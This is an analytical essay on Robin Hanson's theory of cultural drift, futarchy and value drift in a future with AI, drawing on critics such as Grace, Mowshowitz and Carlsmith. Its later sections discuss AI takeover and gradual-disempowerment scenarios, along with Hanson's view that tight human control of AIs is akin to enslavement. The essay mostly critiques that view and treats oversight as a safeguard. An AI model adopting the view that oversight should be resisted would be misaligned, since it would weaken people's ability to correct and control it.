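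To explore the most direct approach, reversing maladaptive changes, Hanson listed 32 trends of the last few centuries, including more schooling, later marriage, weaker ties to kin, more democracy and the abolition of slavery. He asked respondents which were likely maladaptive and how easy each would be to reverse. Complex law and tolerance of mental problems ranked higher than he expected, and few respondents saw heavy medical spending as maladaptive, though he had written about it for years.

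These polls measure opinion, and nobody has shown which trends on the list reduce a culture's chances of lasting. One commenter also pointed out that the wording is ambiguous, since "mental problems" could make a respondent think of depression or of sociopathy. Abolition is on the list too, which shows why adaptiveness can't be the only test of whether to reverse a trend.

The middle approach tries to restore the four parameters. Hanson proposes eight ways to do this, one of which relies on competition among AIs. The other seven are listed below, with the drawbacks of each.

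| Parameter | Proposed change | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Selection pressure | Return of poverty | Famine and disease at premodern rates |
| Selection pressure | Return of war | Death and destruction at premodern rates |
| Selection pressure | Capitalism in every area of life | Market control of marriage, children, law and government |
| Variety | Dozens or more insular cultures | Much less travel, talk and other contact, though trade continues |
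| Changing conditions | An economy that doubles every 200 years, not every 20 | Probably wages near subsistence |
| Internal change | Existing culture becomes sacred | Cultural activists become villains |
| Internal change | Return to the norms of successful cultures before 1700 | Wholesale loss of modern norms |

Respondents rated capitalism and fragmentation highest overall, and saw both as fairly desirable and feasible. They liked the two ways to slow internal change but thought them extremely hard to achieve. They didn't want war to return, but considered it likely and easy to bring about. The respondents mostly know the problem through Hanson, and their rating of fragmentation as feasible leaves open who would make billions of people stop travelling and talking to foreigners.

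Deep multiculturalism is a milder form of fragmentation in which groups within one society differ in important norms, such as those about marriage and child-rearing. Hanson considers it very hard and unpopular, and says it addresses only the lack of variety. Selection also requires some groups to grow faster than others, so a state would have to let groups live by different norms and let some of them fail, including the children born into them.

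### Three long shots

In *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary*, Hanson names three options he considers weakly promising, though each a long shot. A large polity could adopt a very competent form of government and tie it to a sacred long-term goal. Smaller groups could become attached to their own adaptive success. They would use markets to estimate how well each group will be doing in a few centuries, and their leaders would gain or lose as the estimates changed. Or capitalism could take over more of life, which was the most popular option in a poll.

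Hanson uses "capitalism" to mean control by for-profit organisations that use tools such as share prices, hostile takeovers and executives paid in stock. Marriage and friendship are already voluntary, but no such organisation manages them. He suggests that investors could own towns and cities, perhaps with transferable citizenship, and that parents could receive a tradable share of the taxes their children will pay as adults. Investors who bought these shares would have a reason to help raise productive children.

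The second idea depends heavily on interest rates, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a child will pay \$15,000 a year in tax from age 26 to 65, and the parents own a tenth of it. At a 5% interest rate, their share is worth about \$7,600 at birth, which is small compared with the cost of raising a child. At 2%, it is worth about \$25,000. Hanson also wants to let lightly taxed organisations reinvest their returns for generations. He expects this would lower returns and make investors care more about the distant future.

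If for-profit towns improved mainly by replacement, as Hanson thinks industries do, they would need to fail regularly, and a town's failure harms its residents more than a firm's failure harms its customers. A town could also make money by attracting productive adults raised elsewhere. Hanson says that all three options would also require the group using them to be insulated from the wider world's norms and status markers.

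### How futarchy works

The competent government Hanson has in mind is futarchy, in which people vote on a measure of success and betting markets choose the policies. Futarchy is based on decision markets, which estimate what will happen if an organisation makes a particular choice. In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson dates his first post on decision markets to April 1996.

Imagine a country deciding whether to lower its school-leaving age from 18 to 16.

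1. Elected representatives define a welfare index from 0 to 100 that officials will measure in 15 years.
2. The country opens two markets in contracts that pay \$1 per index point. Trades in one market count only if the law changes, and trades in the other count only if it does not.
3. Traders push the price to \$58 in the market for changing the law and \$60 in the market for keeping it.
4. The country keeps the law, because the expected index is higher that way, and refunds every trade in the other market.
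5. Officials measure the index 15 years later. If it is 62, someone who bought at \$60 gains \$2.

Traders can profit from useful knowledge but lose money when they bet on wishful thinking. Voters still decide what counts as success.

*Culture-Guiding Futarchy* adds a long-term goal that a collapsing civilization could not reach, such as having a million people living in space at an early date. Hanson suggests giving this goal a weight of about 30%, with the rest going to things such as peace, income, respect and leisure. He wants citizens to treat the goal as sacred, so they are proud to sacrifice for it.

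Suppose traders expect that changing the school law would raise the score for the space goal from 30 to 40, perhaps because people would start families earlier. The combined index is then

$$0.7 \times 58 + 0.3 \times 40 = 52.6$$

if the law changes, and

$$0.7 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 30 = 51$$

if it does not. The country now changes the law, even though citizens expect to be slightly worse off in ordinary ways. With a weight of 10%, it would have kept the law. Hanson would use early test markets to find which goal and weight give the best chance of preventing collapse.

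He admits that even this might not be enough, because today's best experts have little idea which policies would change a culture in the right way. So he wants to practise on companies first. Traders would bet on a network of linked variables, including a firm's policies, its share price and measures of its culture, and each trader could work on the part they understood. Firms are a hard test, since by Hanson's figures two-thirds of big programmes to change a company's culture fail.

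### Do the prices measure effects?

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that conditional prices show what tends to accompany a decision, which may differ from what the decision causes. In one example, traders buy contracts on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The coin with the higher contract price gets flipped, and its contracts pay \$1 if it lands heads. Buyers of the other coin's contracts get refunds.

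Coin A is the better choice, but B's contracts are worth more if traders will discover B's type before the market closes. If B always lands tails, its price collapses and buyers get their money back. If it always lands heads, they collect \$1. The break-even price $p$ satisfies

$$p = 0.59 \times 1 + 0.41 \times p,$$

so $p = 1$, far above the true 59% chance of heads. Bolton Bailey ran a version of this as a real market, and traders did price B well above A before its type came out.

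In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices are biased in such cases. The bias arises when new information appears after traders set prices but before the decision. He would let insiders trade, announce the timing just before a decision, and make some decisions at random. Where the timing is uncertain, he would hold a market at each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that these repairs fail because the missing information can be spread among the traders. In its example, a market approves a wasteful bronze bull in Times Square because traders think a country would build one only in good times. The market rejects a useful bailout because adopting it would suggest that a crisis is near.

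The bailout case matters most for cultural drift, because a society would probably adopt painful measures against decline when it feared decline. Suppose such a measure always adds five points to an index that would otherwise be 70 in good times and 40 in bad times, which are equally likely. Suppose traders also think there is a 90% chance that times are bad if the measure is adopted, and a 90% chance that they are good if it is rejected. They would then expect the index to be 48 with the measure and 67 without it, so market prices would favor rejecting the measure even though it always helps.

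Deciding 5% of cases by coin flip would lower that link only from 90% to 88%. But that calculation assumes the link is fixed. If the market always rejected the measure, it would be adopted only by coin flip, which is equally likely in good times and bad, and traders would then have reason to price it fairly. So the bias is a real risk, but nobody has shown that it would be the normal result. The essay's real-world evidence is weak. Some conditional markets at Ford were too optimistic about proposed car features, but that optimism may have had other causes.

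### Betting across centuries

A market on when a million people will live in space might not settle for 200 years. At a 3% interest rate, a dollar paid then is worth about a quarter of a cent today. A market could invest traders' stakes so that waiting cost less, but the traders would still die before learning who was right. In practice they would be betting on what later traders will pay, and a shared mistake could last a long time.

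There is little evidence on how well such markets would work. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticises prediction markets for favouring sports bets over important questions, including some long-term or conditional ones. Hanson could instead reward traders for predicting prices a few years ahead, but this would help only if the later prices tracked the distant goal.

### Trials so far

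Real trials have used much shorter time horizons. In 2025, Optimism, a blockchain network, let a play-money market choose five of 22 projects for grants, while its usual council made its own choices. The aim was to increase users' deposits on the network within 84 days. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters took part, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

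The market and the council chose two of the same projects. The market's selections did better overall by about \$32.5 million, mostly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, just outside its top five. The market also chose the worst performer. Traders predicted a total gain about \$200 million too high, which Optimism thinks may be partly because they were using play money and had nothing to lose by exaggerating. In Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, growth before the grants seemed to explain most of the growth afterwards. The two methods differed on only three projects, so the trial can't show which is better.

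Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reports that by October 2026, decision markets governed \$50.5 million across 22 DAOs (organisations run by holders of a digital token). Hanson advises MetaDAO, the best-known platform (Christopher, *The Beauty of Futarchy*, 2025). MetaDAO judges start-up proposals by their effect on a token's price, which traders can see immediately. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposer can abuse even this simple measure by raising the price in the "pass" market without creating matching value, and concludes that human reviewers are still necessary.

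These real decisions, made with real money, show that organisations can run the mechanism. Larger institutions have mostly tried ordinary prediction markets, and Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) describes all the internal trials at Google, Microsoft and the CIA as small. No country has used futarchy to govern, so there is no evidence on whether citizens would accept a market's decision about schooling or marriage.

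### Persuading elites

Hanson has become more pessimistic about that acceptance. In *We Need Elites To Value Adaption*, he writes that he had hoped futarchy could adopt adaptive policies without anyone having to value adaptation. Business journalists already defer to market prices, and he thought other elites might too. He now thinks this deference usually disappears when prices conflict with deeply held morals. He cites answers from five language models, which are weak evidence, and his own experience with the Policy Analysis Market, a Pentagon project that would have taken bets on Middle Eastern politics. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2003 after senators denounced it.

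A sacred goal doesn't remove the problem. Citizens might revere space settlement and still refuse to restrict schooling for its sake. Their reverence would also be a new shared norm, and Hanson's theory gives no reason to expect it to stay fixed for centuries while other norms drift. Voters or their leaders could lower the 30% weight whenever they found its effects painful.

Hanson now argues that cultural elites must come to look much more favourably on "Social Darwinist" values, a position he calls a retreat in defeat. Futarchy would then help them find policies that work, since elites who valued adaptation could still choose badly or pander to their audiences. The whole plan therefore depends on persuading elites to change a deep norm, and they have good reasons to resist. Many would want to know which of their present values they would have to give up, and Hanson can't yet tell them.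 He thinks the plan is unlikely to succeed but worth attempting, partly because what people learn from it may help the next civilization.

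## Value drift in a future with AI

Value drift is change over generations in what people, or the minds that succeed them, want. In *On Value Drift*, the 2018 forerunner of his series on culture, Hanson argued that human values have changed like a random walk, with no obvious limit on how far they can go. Anyone who cares only about futures that share their values should therefore expect to dislike the distant future, with or without AI.

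Hanson expected machines to outcompete people for jobs, but he didn't see why that would make value drift much worse. Human culture already supports a huge range of values, and genetic engineering will widen it. Ems, computer emulations of particular human brains, would be at least as malleable as the people they copy. Other kinds of AI could in principle have any values, but Hanson thought that in the shorter run they would take on roles close to those of humans, so they would stay fairly familiar.

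### How far can human values move?

A random walk is unlimited only if nothing pulls it back. Suppose a society's values move one unit in a random direction each generation. After $t$ generations they will typically be about $\sqrt{t}$ units from where they started, or 32 units after 1,000 generations. Now suppose that human nature also pulls values back towards some core, by a fraction $k$ of their distance from it in each generation. The typical distance from the core then settles at

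$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-(1-k)^2}},$$

which is about 7 units if $k$ is 1% and 2.3 units if $k$ is 10%. Even a weak pull would stop human values from wandering off indefinitely.

Critics of the 2018 post replied that human biology strongly favours some values over others, and that AIs need not share those biases. An AI's values could also change with its next software update.

Hanson's later work supports these critics, because he sees rich societies returning to forager inclinations, which is the kind of pull they have in mind. If a few centuries of wealth can undo thousands of years of farming norms, the pull must be fairly strong. But it would protect human values only while human biology stays roughly the same, and people may alter their genes and brains within 1,000 generations.

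Developers train AIs on human writing, which may keep the AIs' values close to human ones. But as AIs write more of the text that later AIs learn from, the values in that text could drift too.

### What do people want to keep?

In 2023 Hanson discussed these ideas with several people who think about the risks of AI. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased three of the conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested that people's goals have a core, such as experiencing happiness, that has changed much less than the rest. Hanson replied that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with modern people.

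He also asked where Grace would draw the line. Someone who loves a song might not mind if it disappeared as long as hip hop survived. They might accept the end of hip hop if music survived, or even the end of music if people still enjoyed something as difficult and expressive. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop.

People can't say exactly what they want to preserve, but they can still recognise some futures as failures. Grace's example was a process that has no experiences and just makes a number go up. Hanson thought such a future would be cheap to avoid, because customers would pay at least 5% more for assistants with real experiences. Grace suspected that people might prefer assistants without experiences. Customers also can't check whether an assistant has them, so a market would reward AIs for seeming conscious. Hanson answered that the easiest way to seem conscious may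 be to be conscious, but nobody knows whether this is true.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was willing to accept a much wider range of human futures. He said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilization with the values of China in 2000 BC. He also thought that most ancient people would, on reflection, endorse much of the modern world, including the end of slavery. Hanson listed things ancient people would hate, such as the neglect of their gods and the lack of respect for elders. Both men agreed that most people would at first be repelled by the world of a billion years from now.

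Hanson then argued that favouring humans over AIs is a poor kind of loyalty in evolutionary terms. Favouring your family spreads your genes, and favouring your region spreads your genes and your culture. Favouring people on Earth over people who settle in space does neither, because the settlers would carry the same genes and ideas to new places. He thinks AIs are like the settlers.

Mowshowitz objected that AIs will never have human genes. This objection seems decisive for genes, since only humans carry them and AIs could compete with humans for land and energy. Hanson's comparison works only for ideas and designs, which AIs could inherit. That is reassuring only to the extent that AIs would keep the ideas, and Hanson expects AIs' values to become very strange in the long run.

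### Does the case against AI prove too much?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to Hanson's summary in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), they reason that you can infer little about what a mind will want in new conditions from how evolution or training produced it. For example, nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like sucralose or sex with contraception. They conclude that nobody can predict what powerful AIs will want, and that most of the things AIs might want would lead them to kill us. They also argue that happy minds are rare among possible minds, so the AIs probably wouldn't enjoy the world they took.

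Hanson objects that this reasoning would apply equally to any descendants who change through selection or training. If it were sound, people should also expect their own distant descendants to be joyless and to kill anyone weaker. He doubts that joy is so rare, that past training predicts nothing about later wants, and that people can influence AIs only at the start. People might spend a long time observing how AIs behave and rewarding the behavior they like.

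Hanson can't dismiss the sucralose example, because his own account of small families relies on misfirings of the same kind, including contraception. Under a repost of the review, Falk Lieder argued that such misfirings are predictable. Evolved minds use crude detectors for things that used to help them survive, so a new stimulus that resembles the old one will set them off. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have derived poetry, chess or monasticism this way. Both seem right. Lieder's approach gives developers reason to expect that training will misfire somewhere, but they may not be able to use it to work out where in time to prevent it.

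The comparison with human descendants also overlooks timing and attachment. Children normally grow up attached to their parents and gain power as their parents age. Values can change enormously over ten generations without harming anyone who was alive at the start. AIs that became dominant within a decade or two would share the world with billions of people, with no such bond between them. Someone could therefore accept Hanson's view of long-run value drift and still fear that AI will kill people alive today.

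### More control or less?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that even without AI, human values would drift until they produced a world that is worthless by today's standards. He says this would give people who care about the future a reason to exert more control over it, including over human values. Hanson's premise makes AI a less distinctive cause of this loss without making the loss smaller.

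Hanson often points out that we are glad our ancestors didn't fix our values. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because almost any creature is glad that nobody gave it different values. Creatures that wanted to maximise suffering would be glad too. A better test is whether the ancient Greeks would, on reflection, be glad that they left us free. If Aristotle would have come to see that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning has driven much of the change in values, so he can't easily argue this way.

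Hanson has better arguments about the downsides of controlling how values change. He told Mowshowitz that such control would require some form of world government, which would be enormously dangerous, and that creatures whose values could never change would be greatly impoverished. In his conversation with Grace, he feared that a civilization afraid of change would never leave the solar system and would slowly decay there. Mowshowitz said he would accept the risks of global coordination to avoid a disastrous AI.

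Hanson also considers permanent control implausible, but Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that human-level AI would make it technically feasible. Such AI could preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values, and institutions built on it could pursue those values for millions of years or more. If so, people can't rely on drift to undo a bad choice, which is a reason to be wary of making any choice permanent.

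People have many options between controlling AIs permanently and not controlling them at all. For example, they could delay the most powerful AIs for a few decades while they learn how values change. When Grace suggested something similar, Hanson replied that engineers in 1960 would have learned little from spending 20 years just thinking about computers. That is a good objection to waiting idly, but researchers could spend the delay experimenting on weaker AIs.

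### Digital minds and the four parameters

By 2024 Hanson had a new reason to give AIs more freedom. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, posted that July, he asks whether digital minds, his term for AIs and ems, would also suffer from cultural drift. He expects them to take their first norms from human culture. He then goes through the four parameters he had used to explain why human cultures drift.

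Selection pressure would probably rise greatly. Owners can copy a digital mind much faster than the economy can grow, so if regulation allowed it, wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running one. Suppose digital minds start by earning 100 times their running costs, their number doubles every month, and the economy doubles every three months. If wages follow output per mind, the whole surplus disappears in about ten months. Minds and groups would then have no margin for error, like the peasants of 1700.

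A reader asked why poverty and disease should exist in a virtual world. Selection among digital minds doesn't need disease, because a mind that can't pay for its hardware stops running. If digital minds can suffer, using this selection to correct cultural drift raises much the same moral problem as bringing back human poverty.

AI could increase or reduce cultural variety. Easy communication would draw digital minds into a monoculture, but different groups might handle the transition from humans to AIs differently, which would add variety. Hanson doesn't discuss copying in this context, but it could matter more than either factor. A few companies train the leading AI models, and all copies of a model start with the same dispositions, so even a very large population of AIs could have little variety.

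Hanson sees no reason for digital minds to have a very different natural rate of internal change. They would inherit both our reluctance to change and our admiration for people who change the culture. He worries more that frightened humans would control them so tightly that they could never form cultures of their own. He says this would effectively enslave them, and he considers continued cultural drift a neglected downside of AI safety work.

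Hanson thinks an economy of digital minds might double every few months, and he compares their rates of selection and drift with that faster pace. This makes sense for judging whether AI cultures can keep up with their own world, but it is less reassuring for people who live alongside them. If the economy doubled every three months, it would grow as much in one year as it would in 80 years at a pace of one doubling every 20 years. In the 2025 review, Hanson doubts that clock time matters, compared with the rate of events that "key creatures" experience. But biological humans would still live by the clock, and the argument works only if they are no longer the key creatures.

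### Research without people

AI could also change Hanson's timetable. In the 2024 post, he estimated that before a shrinking population halted innovation, the world would make only as much progress as it would have made in a little over half a century at earlier rates. But he said human-level AI might arrive first and solve the population problem, if digital minds can fully substitute for people.

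AI would not have to do most of the research to prevent a stall. Suppose human research effort shrinks by 1% a year and AI now contributes a tenth as much as people do. If total research is the sum of the two, AI's contribution has to grow by only 10% a year to keep the total from falling. But if every discovery needs a fixed amount of human work, research will still shrink with the population, no matter how many machines there are.

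AI already does original research. In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal model found the results and a computer checked the proofs, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warned that AI will keep gaining capabilities that people hadn't considered in advance. Low fertility therefore looks much less likely to halt innovation than it did when Hanson began the series. AI research would remove that harm of population decline, but it wouldn't raise fertility or restore selection between human cultures.

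### Could markets keep AI cultures adaptive?

By July 2026, Hanson had become a bit more optimistic. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he notes that most people seem strongly opposed to letting capitalism run much more of human life but more relaxed about letting it run the world of AIs. He thinks market competition could drive cultural evolution among AIs hard enough to end drift, if human-level AI or ems arrive before today's civilization falls.

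Hanson thinks people could prevent this by loving or hating AIs too much. People who loved AIs might give them rights and shield them from the market, as they do with humans, while people who feared AIs might pass laws that tied AI values to human culture. He hopes for an attitude in between.

In Hanson's theory, ordinary competition improves tools and skills more readily than shared norms. For competition to improve AIs' norms, groups of AIs would have to live by different norms, stay fairly separate, and grow or fail as groups. Firms that sell similar models to the same customers under the same laws may not produce such groups.

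### Adaptive for whom?

A reader of the post asked why humans would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. The reader also complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" to mean several different things. A habit that helps an AI earn profits can lead its owner to run more copies without helping people or their cultures survive. For example, an AI companion that keeps its users at home every evening might spread widely and leave them with fewer children.

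Once AIs carry culture too, selection can favour norms that make it harder to raise children. For example, two cultures might each begin with 90 people and 10 AIs, and Culture A's norms might help AIs multiply but make it harder to raise children.

| | People, before and after | AIs, before and after | Total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture A | 90 → 72 | 10 → 100 | 100 → 172 |
| Culture B | 90 → 90 | 10 → 20 | 100 → 110 |

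Culture A grows from half of all members to 61%, even though it loses a fifth of its people. If people were the only carriers of culture, selection would favour culture B. Selection between cultures is strong in this example, as Hanson wants, but it makes things worse for humans.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen to a whole civilization without any AI plotting to take over. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. As AIs become better workers, artists and even companions, that need disappears, and people who resist the change lose out to those who don't. These pressures reinforce each other. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. AI also gives the state new power over their culture, which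 makes it harder for citizens to organise.

One answer is that humans still select which AIs survive. A commenter on the 2025 review quoted Maarten Boudry's comparison of AIs with dogs, which evolved to be friendly because breeders decided which ones could reproduce. Companies and customers now similarly choose which AIs to keep. Even without jobs, people could still choose if they owned the companies and the law protected their property.

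This is a real safeguard, but it depends on who holds power. Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too readily that laws will still protect humans when AIs have most of the hard power. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion, and through them the rules. Market selection might therefore keep AIs useful to people as long as people remain in charge, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

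### Human oversight in 2026

AI developers are currently committed to some of the control that Hanson criticises. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic says it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed a five-part plan for AI legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

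These measures would hardly affect Hanson's timetable, since the wait is only three months and he expects cultures to decline over centuries. Oversight is a bigger obstacle to his remedy, because AIs that accept human correction can't fully control their own cultures. But their values can still change under oversight, and companies can still compete by offering AIs with different characters. Oversight also lets humans keep choosing which traits AIs pass on, as breeders do with animals, and human safety in a market for AIs seems to depend on that.

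Other people would give AIs more power than this. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, recoils from Elon Musk's suggestion that humanity would do well to serve as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Hanson's argument depends on AIs being our descendants and doesn't require them to be especially happy. The warning about extinction still applies to him, because he told Mowshowitz that he doesn't care much if people fail to control AIs in the long run, since he considers AIs his descendants.

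### Can Hanson fear one kind of change and welcome the other?

Hanson fears cultural drift among humans but welcomes large changes in the values of AIs. These views are compatible if he objects only to change that selection doesn't guide. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, a podcast interview with The Trajectory, he warned that the present world order will probably collapse and give way to something more adaptive. AIs under strong selection could be that successor, and he would count them as part of humanity's lineage. In September 2026, he was still urging readers not to "other" AIs, or treat them as alien outsiders.

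But the Amish and the Haredim also descend from earlier human societies and are already adaptive. If being an adaptive descendant were enough, Hanson should welcome their victory at least as much as a victory by AIs. He doesn't, because he cares which values survive and expects these groups to abandon open inquiry and much else that he values.

Hanson could reply that AIs would keep more of what he values than the Amish would, because AIs learn from the whole of modern culture, including its science, and their makers want them to innovate. That may well be true of the first generations, but he expects AI values to change without limit after that. Competition will preserve open inquiry among AIs only as long as it helps them compete. Grace and Mowshowitz's worry about what AIs would discard is therefore as legitimate as Hanson's worry about what the Amish would discard.
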